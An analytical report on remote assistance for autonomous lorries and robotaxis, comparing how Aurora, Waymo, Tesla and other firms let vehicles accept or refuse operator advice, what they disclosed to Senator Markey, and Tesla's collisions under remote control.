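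Icy roads are known and unsafe, so Aurora does not send lorries out on them. Nobody may have planned for a helicopter landing on the motorway, but Aurora expects the software to track it as a generic object and steer round it. Aurora describes situations that are both unknown and unsafe as the core challenge, and counts those that remain as residual risk. Its example is a lorry carrying an oversized load, such as a wind turbine blade, that no developer had thought of. The software might fail to track it properly and behave unsafely. No part would have failed, and the software might have no reason to ask for help. Aurora says its lorries have since met such loads and can handle them.

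Whether the alert goes out depends on how the software misinterprets the traffic guard. In Aurora's example, the vehicle stops, and the stop triggers the alert. If the software instead mistook the guard for a pedestrian standing at the roadside and drove on into the closed street, that alert would never go out.

Aurora's strongest safeguard is generic object tracking, which lets a truck avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. This works for solid obstacles in plain view but helps much less when the truck must understand what something means, such as a hand signal or a row of cones that closes a lane without physically blocking it.

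Command Center staff are another possible defence. According to the 2025 safety report, operators monitor the fleet remotely and may start a support session themselves, so an attentive operator might notice a lorry behaving oddly and ask it to pull over. Aurora has not published how many lorries each operator watches or how closely. Watching for rare trouble over a 12-hour shift is also the kind of task that Aurora, in 2019, thought people were bad at. Relying on an operator to notice would also make safety depend on outside help, which the fail-safe principle rules out.

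Engineers can also lower the threshold at which the lorry requests help. This produces more unnecessary requests but fewer cases where the lorry needs help and doesn't request it. Unnecessary requests take up staff time, so the operator of a growing fleet has a financial reason to raise the threshold. Even with a low threshold, the lorry won't request help when its software is confident but wrong.

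### What Aurora has published and what it has withheld

Aurora has published the top four levels of its safety case framework and an account of how it decides that a claim has been met, but not the full supporting evidence. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, teams define what would satisfy a claim and gather the evidence, and other Aurora employees, called Safety Case Leads, judge whether it is good enough. The company's measure of progress, which tracks how much of the argument its own assessors have accepted, had reached 97 per cent by the end of October 2024. It does not measure how safe the lorries were.

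Some of the evidence is about driving skill. Aurora recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven lorries between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In the 29 cases where its ADS could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, Aurora concluded from simulation that the ADS would have prevented the crash. The result is relevant to hazards that human drivers fail to handle, but not to mistakes that only software would make.

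The certification company TÜV SÜD spent two months in 2024 auditing Aurora's safety management against AVSC guidance and reported that Aurora exceeded it. The audit assessed the organisation, not how its lorries behave when a request goes unanswered. Edge Case, a safety engineering company, has announced that facts support Aurora's safety claims, but Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board.

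Aurora's driverless trucks still have limited experience on the road. After the company's third-quarter results in 2025, Trucking Dive reported that five trucks were regularly delivering freight and that Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles. At the time, the trucks carried an observer at the request of the manufacturer Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora planned to run new trucks without an observer in 2026. Even 100,000 miles without a failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one per 33,000 miles.

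Markey asked Aurora for several numbers that would help outsiders judge the design. When he asked how often its lorries request assistance, Aurora answered that the frequency "varies". It also did not give the latency, the share of requests that change the lorry's plan, or the number of operators at its two sites, in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. It called operational details commercially sensitive and offered a private briefing. When Markey asked about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, Aurora repeated that operators only advise. That answer leaves open whether such an incident has occurred, since bad advice can contribute to a crash.

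The missing latency figure matters least, because the design is meant to be safe however long a reply takes, even if none comes. The frequency of requests matters more. If trucks asked for help once every 1,000 miles and 1 per cent of requests went unanswered, a truck would have to stop because nobody replied about once every 100,000 miles. With ten times as many requests, that would happen about once every 10,000 miles. Each stop carries some risk, and nobody outside Aurora can estimate the total risk without the real figures. Aurora reported in late 2024 that over 80 per cent of commercial loads between Dallas and Houston needed no on-site support, but that figure does not count remote help.

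Beuse and Lieu argued that every company should openly share its safety case, but they opposed making safety cases compulsory because they thought this would turn them into a box-ticking exercise. Aurora has shared the structure of its safety argument but little of the evidence others would need to test it.

Markey did not request the figure most relevant to Koopman's objection, which is how often a lorry should have requested assistance but did not. Aurora reviews recordings of its remote assistance sessions, but a recording starts only when an operator opens the assistance software. To find the missed requests, the company would have to search the logs of journeys without a request.

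## Waymo: requests, advice and the right to reject

Aurora has written much less about how its lorries handle a reply from remote assistance than about how they stop when none comes. Waymo, whose driverless taxis were giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, has published the fullest account of how vehicles handle replies. It includes a 2024 explainer with video examples, a letter to Senator Markey and a summary of an outside audit, but almost every claim in it comes from Waymo itself.

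### From request to advice

In Waymo's system, the car starts the exchange by sending a request. Software assigns it to a remote operator in a shared pool, who spends a few seconds on it and then returns to the pool for another request, possibly from a different car. Operators do not monitor particular cars, the company wrote in its letter to Markey of 17 February 2026.

The software sends a request only to an operator who has passed a certification test for that type of request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Others call for a path round an obstacle. An operator's account gives access only to the tools covered by that person's certification, and operators cannot change those permissions. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a senior group in the United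 States called the Event Response Team.

According to Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response*, the operator sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional reconstruction of what the car has detected. The reconstruction contains any mistakes the car has made, so an operator who compares it with the video may notice an object that the software has missed or misread.

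In most exchanges, the car sends a question and an operator answers it. If a road crew has arranged its cones in an unusual pattern, for example, the question may be which lane the cones close. Operators can also use their own judgement to mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. They do not steer or brake, although Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it has so far used only in training.

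Even after receiving advice, the car may stop if its software determines that this is safest. It can sometimes set off again by itself. Otherwise, a roadside crew drives it away.

### Requests that end before the answer

Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an operator has answered. Suppose a car stops behind a delivery van and sends a request, but the van pulls away three seconds later. The car then drives on without needing the answer. The cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, so some requests never need an answer.

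A count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. But the requests that operators answer are harder than average, because the cars resolve most of the easy ones before a person replies. The car's own assessment is probably least reliable in these harder scenes, and the car has to use that assessment to check the operator's answer.

A car that resolves a question by itself may get the answer wrong. Waymo has not published how often that happens, or what percentage it means by a "vast majority".

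### How a planner can use advice without obeying it

Waymo wrote that it designed its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions "based on real-time conditions". It has not published the software that does this, but a simplified model shows how such a refusal can work. A planner generates many possible trajectories, each of which is a path together with the time at which the car reaches each point on it. It discards the unsafe ones and picks the cheapest of the rest. In symbols, it chooses the trajectory *τ* that minimises

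*C*(*τ*) + *R*(*τ*) − *A*(*τ*)

on the condition that *d*ᵢ(*τ*, *t*) ≥ *m* for every object *i* and every moment *t*.

*C* is a penalty for delay and discomfort, *R* is a penalty for things the car normally avoids, such as driving over someone's driveway, and *A* is a bonus for following the operator's advice. *d*ᵢ is the distance between the car and the software's predicted position for object *i* at time *t*, and *m* is the smallest distance the designers accept.

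A proposed path raises *A* for trajectories that follow it. It does not change the condition on distance, so the planner still discards any trajectory that would bring the car too close to a cyclist, however large the increase in *A*. The car executes a trajectory along the proposed path if one meets the condition now, and waits if only a later start would meet it. The car can also alter the path slightly to meet the condition, for example by passing half a metre further from a parked van. If nothing resembling the proposal is safe, the car rejects it and stays where it is, or sends another request.

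The planner repeats this calculation many times a second, so a car that has started along a proposed path can still abandon it.

### The cyclist

In a video accompanying Waymo's 2024 explainer, an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will shortly be in the way. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road when the operator proposes it. The explainer also describes what appears to be the same scene, in which a truck cannot get through a narrow street. The operator's guidance let the car make room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars do not normally do.

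A hypothetical example shows why waiting is enough. The suggested path crosses the cyclist's line of travel, and the car would occupy the crossing point from 1 to 5 seconds after setting off. The cyclist is 20 metres from that point and rides at 5 metres per second, so they will arrive after 4 seconds, while the car is still there. The planner therefore rules out an immediate start. If the car follows the same path but sets off 5 seconds later, it occupies the crossing point from 6 to 10 seconds, after the cyclist has passed, so the trajectory is safe.

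In the model's terms, the operator's advice outweighed the car's usual avoidance of driveways (*R*) but not the requirement to keep clear of the cyclist. A right to reject should work this way, because advice that could override the distance check would be close to remote driving.

Waymo chose this example, and it is favourable to the company. The cyclist was in view, and the software had already identified them and predicted their movement. The operator's suggestion was sensible but a few seconds early. The video does not show how a car responds when the operator is plainly wrong.

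### Facts are harder to check than paths

Operators supply information about objects as well as paths, and this information can change what the safety check covers. When the operator in J3016's example identifies an object as an empty bag, the vehicle removes it from the list of objects to avoid, so the distance condition no longer applies to it. If the operator has misidentified the object, the planner will still treat the path as clear.

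*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, by Koopman, raises a similar case, in which an operator tells a car the colour of a traffic light. Koopman argues that the operator is doing part of the driving task, and says an operator did this in a reported Waymo mishap. J3016 gives his argument some support, since it counts recognising objects as part of driving. Waymo told a Senate hearing in early February 2026 that the operator's information was "just one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades.

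It is more useful to ask what grounds the automated driving system has for overruling a particular input than to count the inputs, because their number does not show who is driving. If an operator proposes a path that would hit a cyclist, the car has its own measurement of where the cyclist is. But if an operator reports that a traffic light the car cannot read is green, the car may have only indirect clues, such as whether traffic is crossing in front of it.

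Koopman also suggests that Waymo's cars might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds during a request. That description fits less well, because a person must constantly supervise the driving at Level 2, and Waymo's operators do not. He also asked whether Waymo had ever stated in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. The letter to Markey, sent about two weeks later, said that they do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", but it did not discuss traffic lights.

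The value of the right to reject depends on how often the car catches an operator's wrong answers. If operators are wrong once in 100 answers and the car misses one in 100 of those errors, it acts on a wrong answer once in 10,000 answers. If it misses half of the errors, because it asked about scenes it could not interpret, it acts on a wrong answer once in 200. Waymo has published neither rate. In Austin, a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer about a school bus, a case examined in a later section.

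Waymo also counts refusal as a defence against hackers, since the car can reject unsafe guidance whoever sent it. The same limit applies, because the car would probably reject an intruder's proposal to drive into a wall but might accept a false report that a red light is green.

### Refusal claims at four other companies

In letters of 3 March 2026, four other companies told Markey that their vehicles can also refuse guidance. Motional's *Smart Choices*, an article on its website, adds some detail to the company's letter.

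| Company | Who proposes | Who checks | What happens on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | The operator assesses the scene or suggests a path | The ADS, which decides whether and how to act | The vehicle does not act on the guidance |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a choice for approval, or the operator suggests one | The ADS, which must validate every suggestion | The ADS rejects, adjusts or delays |
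| Motional | The vehicle sends a plan, which the operator approves or replaces | The ADS, at the moment of execution | The vehicle does not proceed, and vehicle and operator look for another solution |
| Nuro | The operator gives limited, structured input | The ADS | The ADS overrides the input |

In Waymo's system and the other four, the software that requests help also checks the operator's response. No company describes a separate checker with its own sensors. The designs differ more in whether the vehicle or the operator proposes the plan. When the vehicle offers plans and the operator picks one, even a careless operator can only choose a plan the vehicle has already classified as drivable. When the operator draws a new path, the vehicle's check has to catch every flaw in it. Motional and May Mobility describe both methods, so even their systems sometimes rely on the check alone.

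Companies also differ on what an operator can authorise. May Mobility's operators can approve behaviour outside what the company has approved in advance. Motional claims in an article that its cars accept no manoeuvre that breaks driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a car park. But it also gives the example of a car calling an operator because its only way forward is across a lane divider. The operator could not help that car if the ban had no exceptions. Presumably operators can waive some rules but not others, though Motional has not listed which.

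None of the letters gives the number of suggestions that vehicles have refused. Motional wrote that it has had no crash or near miss in which its remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer the same question, calling the information confidential.

### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the letter, reported that about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. They supported a fleet of 3,000 cars ("over 3,000" in the letter) that drove more than 4 million miles a week. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which is part of the American half. Waymo has not disclosed how many operators it has in total, and techyes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines*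 (2026) corrects an earlier version that mistook the 70 for the total.

The service has since grown, from six US cities in February to 15 in August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimated the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of operators. If it still had 70 on duty, each would support about 57 to 64 cars, but it may well have hired more.

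The February figures work out at one operator for about 43 cars. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* made it roughly 41 and took this as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control for the vast majority of the time. The ratio does show that nobody is driving each car remotely. But it says little about how often the cars need advice, because that also depends on how busy the operators are and how long each request takes:

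requests per hour = *N* × *u* × 3,600 / *h*

Here *N* is the number of operators on duty, *u* is the share of their time they spend on requests, and *h* is the number of seconds each request takes. If 70 operators are busy half the time and each request takes 20 seconds, they handle 6,300 requests an hour. That is about 1.06 million a week, or one for every 4 miles the fleet drives. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each request takes a minute, they handle 420 an hour, or one for every 57 miles. The frequency of help can therefore differ by a factor of 15 at the same ratio of operators to cars.

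Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, parked or under repair, so the number driving at any moment is uncertain. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an illustrative average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 for each operator on duty. Some of those operators would be arranging a tow or inspecting a dirty cabin rather than advising a car about the road.

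Waymo records how often its cars request help, by city and time of day, but refused to give Markey the records. It argued that the records are trade secrets and that the raw number of requests is not material because the cars resolve most of them themselves. It also said that requests per mile have fallen "materially" but gave no figure. Markey (2026) wrote to the head of the US road-safety regulator on 31 March 2026 that the companies' refusal to disclose how often operators intervene raises questions about how autonomous their vehicles are.

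Waymo is right that the raw count of requests would mislead. It could instead publish how many answers its cars acted on per million miles, which would leave out the requests that resolve themselves. Motional came closer to a useful disclosure when it told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. But these are shares of an undisclosed total, so they do not show whether its cars need help more or less often than before.

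### What TÜV SÜD audited

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, which had audited Aurora the year before, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors assessed how the company trains operators and applies its procedures, and spent several days at an operations site. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's 2023 guideline. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that the audit covered cybersecurity and whether the operators' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

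Neither account mentions a test in which someone gave a car bad advice to see whether it would refuse. Operators who follow their training are less likely to give wrong answers, but finding that they follow it does not show how a car responds to a wrong answer. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, looking at how the company writes claims, identifies evidence and runs the process. That audit might have covered evidence about refusal, but Waymo's summary does not mention any.

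The audit is also becoming dated, since it predates SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, published in August 2026. A critic quoted by techyes points out that there is no "ongoing independent oversight" to confirm that Waymo's practice matches its claims.

Waymo says it validates the system in every software release cycle, which is its most relevant statement about refusal. This is the right time to test, since an update to the planner could break the check. But Waymo has not described the tests or published the results.

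### Evidence that refusal works

An independent laboratory could test refusal by giving a car deliberately wrong advice, in simulation and then on a closed track. The advice would need to include paths that run into visible objects, paths that were safe when the operator drew them but no longer are, and false statements about lights, cones and stopped vehicles. The laboratory should report the results for each kind separately, because a car might refuse every path into a cyclist but accept every false report of a green light.

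The test would also have to include good advice. A car that refused everything would reject every error but be useless on the road, so testers would have to report both the share of bad advice the car accepts and the share of good advice it rejects. The number of trials matters too. If a car accepted none of 300 wrong suggestions, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it accepts fewer than about 1 in 100 of that kind. To show that it accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials in which it accepted none.

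Waymo may already have much of the evidence from ordinary service. It logs every interaction, checks samples of operators' work for correctness, and withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake. Each mistake it finds also shows whether the car rejected the wrong answer. Even at the lower of the two workloads above, about 70,000 requests a week, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 70 wrong answers a week. Waymo could publish how many wrong answers its reviewers found and how many of those the cars refused, and an outside auditor could use the recordings to check how each case was classified.

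Crash reports would be a poor record of operators' mistakes. If a car accepts a wrong answer from an operator and passes illegally without hitting anyone, there may be no collision to report. For cases that did end in a collision, readers can look for an operator's involvement in the accounts Waymo sends to the federal regulator, which it does not redact.

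## Operator tools: from yes-or-no answers to Tesla's low-speed control

Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) five collisions that happened while a remote operator was moving the car. The operators were driving the cars directly, rather than giving advice the car could refuse, and hit a fence, a barricade, a tree stump, a parked car and a rubbish container. The other six companies Markey questioned say they do not use this kind of control. Designers can limit the harm an operator's mistake can do by restricting which commands the interface offers.

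### Seven tools, from least to most authority

| Tool | A mistake it permits | What the vehicle can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Reporting a red light as green | Whatever its own sensors show about the same fact, which may be little |
| Approving the vehicle's plan | Agreeing to cross a solid line when the car ahead is only queuing | The whole route, before and during the manoeuvre |
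| Correcting what it perceives | Marking a solid object as an empty bag | All other objects, but perhaps not that one |
| Closing a lane | Closing the wrong lane, which causes a detour or a stop | Everything in the lanes that remain |
| Drawing a path | Leading the vehicle to the wrong side of a row of cones | Collisions with objects it has detected, and whether it can make the turns |
| Ordering a stop | Stopping the vehicle on a level crossing | The choice of stopping place, if the design leaves that to the vehicle |
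| Moving the vehicle directly | Steering into a fence | Only what the designers have left switched on |

Giving a remote operator more control over the vehicle is not always more dangerous. An operator who draws a path has more control over the vehicle's movement than one who corrects its perception, but the vehicle can check and refuse a path more reliably than it can check a correction.

Closing a lane is less risky than reopening one or ordering a stop, because it only takes options away. Reopening a lane gives the vehicle an option that its software had ruled out, and a mistake could put it in front of oncoming traffic. Ordering a stop also takes options away, but a badly placed stop can be dangerous. Aurora reduces that risk by letting the lorry choose where on the shoulder to stop, which a remote button wired straight to the brakes would not allow.

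Designers can further limit a tool through its on-screen interface. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, had people guide a car by clicking on a photograph of the road ahead. Clicking anywhere other than the road produced an error message. This rule prevents operators from choosing a path off the road, but not one into the wrong lane.

### Letting the vehicle write the menu

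An operator can get a vehicle past a blocked lane by approving a plan, without being allowed to design the route. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) presents a version in which the vehicle works out possible exceptions to the rules and asks a person to choose between them.

Normally their vehicle plans only on ordinary roads. When it finds no way forward, it temporarily adds other options to its map: bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line, in that order of preference. It then searches for the cheapest routes, where the cost of a stretch of road is

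*c* = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂/*p*

Here *d* is the length of the stretch, *p* is how acceptable the designers consider that kind of surface or exception, and the two weights *w* set the balance between a short route and an acceptable one. Suppose *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 20. The formula gives 80 for a 60-metre detour over a bus driveway with a *p* of 1, and 140 for a 40-metre detour over a pavement with a *p* of 0.2. The vehicle recommends the driveway because its value is lower, although the detour is longer.

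A second planner turns the best routes, usually no more than three, into curves that the vehicle can drive without hitting anything it has detected. The operator sees each path together with the rule it would break, and picks one. The vehicle checks the reply, drives the path and can still abandon it for a safe stop. Majstorović and Diermeyer divide responsibility in the same way, with the operator responsible for the legality of the exception and the vehicle for driving and safety.

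A careless operator could still choose the pavement when the driveway was free. The menu can also fail when the vehicle detects something that does not exist. If it mistakes a reflection for a wall, every route has to avoid that wall, and in a narrow street there may be no route left. The software then reports no candidates, so the operator has nothing to approve. Majstorović and Diermeyer present the method as a proof of concept, tested in a driving simulator, so their test does not show how often real vehicles would find no route.

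### What Tesla's operators can do

According to Tesla's letter to Markey of 26 March 2026, operators respond to requests for help from the car or a passenger. They can give advice, alter the car's path, and change its destination or waypoints. They can also reboot systems, lock or unlock the doors, and nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Tesla did not say how far or how fast a nudge moves the car, or whether the car checks for obstacles while it moves.

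If none of this works, an operator may temporarily take direct control. Tesla described this as a last resort that lets the company move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. Direct control is remote driving under J3016's definitions, even if it is brief, but that classification does not settle its legal status.

Tesla surrounds direct control with several limits, and each prevents a different kind of accident.

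The operator can take control only when the car is stopped, which gives them time to understand the scene before they start steering. As long as the rule held, it would also prevent an intruder from taking over a car in fast traffic. Tesla's letter is slightly inconsistent on this point, since another passage allows operators to take control at 2 mph or less.

Once the operator has control, the car will not exceed 10 mph. At that speed it has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph. It also stops sooner, which matters more when the operator's video is delayed. If the operator takes 1 second to react, the link adds 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels about 7.8 metres before stopping from 10 mph and about 1.2 metres from 2 mph. The cap makes serious injury less likely, but the car could still hit something a few metres away.

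Tesla also limits acceleration but gives no figure. At 1 metre per second squared, for example, a car would take 4.5 seconds and 10 metres to reach 10 mph, so an operator who pressed the wrong pedal would have some chance to notice.

The car checks the connection quality and its own systems before it accepts commands, which keeps an operator from setting off on a poor link or with faulty brakes. Tesla did not explain what the car does if the link deteriorates during a manoeuvre. The car's software must also grant the operator access, but Tesla did not say whether the software can take control back.

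Tesla's list of limits does not include collision avoidance. Tesla gave these limits as examples, so the list may be incomplete, but the crash reports suggest that the omission matters.

### Five collisions under remote control

Tesla redacted the written accounts in its crash reports for about a year, then released them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) identified three collisions under remote control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek count, adds two from August 2026.

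| Date and place | What the operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV, beside a concrete mixer lorry | about 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A rubbish container in an alley | about 1 mph |

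In July 2025 a safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help because the car would not move forward. The operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. The monitor suffered minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*, a press report reposted by celebsover50. Tesla reported only property damage in the Houston crash and the two August crashes.

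An operator can obey both the speed cap and the standstill rule and still hit a stationary object. The speed cap appears to have worked, since every collision happened below 10 mph. The standstill rule also appears to have worked in January 2026. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the operator took over when the car had stopped, then drove straight ahead into the barricade at about 9 mph.

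Delay probably did not cause the slowest crashes, since a car at 0.4 mph moves only about 5 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. The operator in Dallas was steering through a narrow gap and probably misjudged the clearance on camera. Aurora gave this kind of error in 2019 as one of its reasons for ruling out remote driving altogether. A car that kept measuring the distance to the SUV could have stopped itself. But if grass hid the stump in Houston from the car's sensors as well as from the operator, collision avoidance would not have helped there, and low speed was the only protection left.

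The three crashes after Tesla's letter were all at 2 mph or less, while the two before it were at 8 and 9 mph. Tesla may have tightened its practice, but five crashes are too few to tell.

The crash reports also cannot be used to calculate how risky direct control is. Tesla files one only when there has been a crash, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek observed. Five reported collisions in 50 takeovers would be a terrible record, but in 5,000 takeovers they would be a rate of 0.1 per cent. Tesla has not disclosed the number of takeovers, calling such details trade secrets. Futurism reported that Markey found this refusal "especially concerning" because Tesla's operators may drive. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that companies keep such numbers quiet because they would show how limited the systems are.

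Tesla's letter also did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote assistance had played a part, although two had happened by then. A search for remote drivers in the standard fields of NHTSA's form would have missed both. The entry for the January crash, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, lists the automated driving system as engaged and the driver type as "None", while the written account describes a teleoperator in control. Tesla first entered a remote operator as the driver for the Houston crash. According to Electrek, its earlier reports either left that field blank or listed someone inside the car.

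### Waymo's tool and May Mobility's ban

Waymo's letter describes its 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. The tool is only for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of the US-based Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

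Fixed angles remove most of the difficulty of remote steering. Neumeier's simulator drivers turned the wheel further as delay increased, but a Waymo specialist has no steering wheel. Engineers can also calculate in advance the strip of ground the car will cover at a given angle. The specialist still has to decide whether that strip is clear, and could wrongly judge it clear when someone is standing on the shoulder. Waymo did not state whether the car would stop for that person by itself.

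A car that needs 15 metres to leave its lane takes about 17 seconds to do so at 2 mph. That is slow compared with traffic at 65 mph, but much quicker than waiting for a roadside crew.

Waymo reserves its tool for fast roads, but Tesla's car in Houston was at the end of a quiet residential street. The incident therefore fits Waymo's exception less closely than Electrek suggested when it wrote that the exception describes almost exactly what happened. If a Waymo car had got stuck in the same place, the tool as described would not have been available, and the car would presumably have waited for someone to come and drive it away.

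Waymo also denies in its letter that any human can "start driving an AV remotely". The specialist does not steer continuously, which supports the claim, but a person who decides when and in which direction a car sets off does more than supply information.

May Mobility's operators have "zero direct access" to the systems that control speed, braking, steering or the vehicle's path. Motional likewise wrote that its driving system cannot hand authority to a remote operator.

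Leaving a tool out is safer than restricting it, at least against intruders and software bugs. Tesla's cars must contain software that accepts steering commands from outside, so their safety depends on the limits on those commands working every time. An intruder who got into May Mobility's operator interface could send bad suggestions but not steering commands, because the interface has none. Without remote steering, however, someone has to travel to a vehicle that rejects every suggestion.

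### Limits on the people

The companies also use software to control who may use a tool, and on which vehicle.

Under Waymo's certification rules, an operator trained only to check whether a cabin is clean cannot suggest a path. Motional gives each person only the access their job requires, a principle known as least privilege. Its operators see the exterior camera feeds but not the interior ones. Motional also separates duties so that no single employee holds every permission.

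Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect only to the car that the software assigns them. An employee therefore could not simply call up a former partner's car to follow or interfere with the journey. The same restriction prevents operators from helping a car that is behaving oddly but has not asked for help. Aurora makes the opposite trade-off by letting its staff start sessions themselves.

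Tesla and Waymo use multi-factor authentication with a physical device as one of the factors, so an intruder in another country couldn't get in with a stolen password alone. Waymo also restricts remote assistance to company computers that identify themselves cryptographically, and Zoox sends its traffic over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

Logging lets a company find out who sent what, although it can't stop a mistake as it happens. May Mobility writes every operator's proposal into the vehicle's log and also records operators' screens. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. Operators who know they are being recorded have a reason to be careful, and investigators can replay a crash.

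These measures work well against intruders, untrained staff and prying employees, but they do little to prevent mistakes by a certified operator who has logged in properly and connected to the right car. Nothing in Tesla's accounts of the five collisions suggests that the operators lacked authorisation, so better passwords would not have prevented the collisions.

### What studies have found about the tools

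Researchers have rarely compared the tools with one another. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and found that every comparison was between direct control and another tool. In two of them, operators had fewer collisions with shared control, in which the operator steers but the vehicle overrules inputs that would cause a crash. In another, drawing a trajectory coped better with delay but took longer.

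Brecht and colleagues invited eight specialists to a workshop in Munich. The specialists watched five simulated scenes of a stuck vehicle and rated six tools for each on a five-point scale. The scenes were a non-existent obstacle in a one-way street, an unmapped construction site, a badly parked car at a junction, a car blocking a lane beside a solid line, and a left turn across busy traffic. In the averaged rankings below, 1 is best.

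| Tool | Low risk from operator's mistakes | Speed | Tolerance of a poor network | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Drawing a trajectory that the vehicle must follow | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Drawing waypoints that the vehicle may adjust | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Choosing among the vehicle's paths | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Correcting perception | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

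Controllability here means how well an operator can judge how critical a situation is and take countermeasures. Direct control ranked first on controllability and last on the other three measures. Correcting perception was the fastest tool, but the specialists considered mistakes with it riskier than mistakes with waypoints. That fits what the tools do, since correcting perception can mean deleting an obstacle, while setting waypoints means proposing a path around it.

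The best tool depended heavily on the scene. Correcting perception came first for the non-existent obstacle but last for the left turn, where half the specialists thought it could not solve the problem at all, because the vehicle had detected the traffic correctly but was too cautious to use a gap. Shared control came first for the left turn and the construction site. It also came first in the overall vote, with correcting perception and choosing a path tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend building all three tools.

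The specialists gave opinions on tools that nobody operated during the workshop, and three of the eight came from companies that provide remote operation. They also assumed that direct control and trajectory drawing had no collision avoidance, which partly explains why those two did badly. The case for shared control over direct control is still strong, because the earlier experiments also favored shared control. It might have prevented Tesla's collisions with the fence, the barricade and the SUV, if the car had detected them.

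Under shared control, if a car has stopped for an obstacle that does not exist, its collision avoidance will also prevent the operator from driving on. Brecht and colleagues therefore want operators to be able to overrule the car's perception while driving. That would bring back the risk of an operator hitting a real obstacle, unless the override applied only to the object the operator had examined.

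Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center tested a workstation with seven screens in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. They analysed results from 34 participants, all with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of people who supervise driverless vehicles. Each participant cleared a car to drive through a puddle it had misclassified as an obstacle, set waypoints round a parked vehicle, and chose a new route when a road was closed.

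With no other work to do, participants took an average of 33 seconds to give clearance, 51 to set waypoints and 46 to choose a route, after spending about 7 seconds accepting the request. Giving clearance was clearly quicker, but the difference between the other two tasks was too small to be reliable. Choosing from the vehicle's suggested routes may therefore save less time than the specialists in Munich expected, although those two tasks involved different scenes and different numbers of steps.

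Participants then repeated the tasks while comparing spoken digits from memory, to simulate the demands of a second vehicle. They took about 7 seconds longer with the harder version, which required remembering the digit before last, than with the easier one. Neither version's times differed reliably from those without a second task, but practice may have hidden part of the effect because everyone had done the tasks without distraction first.

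These times are far longer than the "matter of seconds" that Waymo reports. The participants were new to the workstation, while Waymo's operators train for each type of request. Schrank and colleagues measured speed, workload and how well participants felt they understood the situation, but their performance measures did not include how often participants approved the wrong thing. Wolf and Diermeyer add that the study was not designed to identify which items on the seven screens operators needed.

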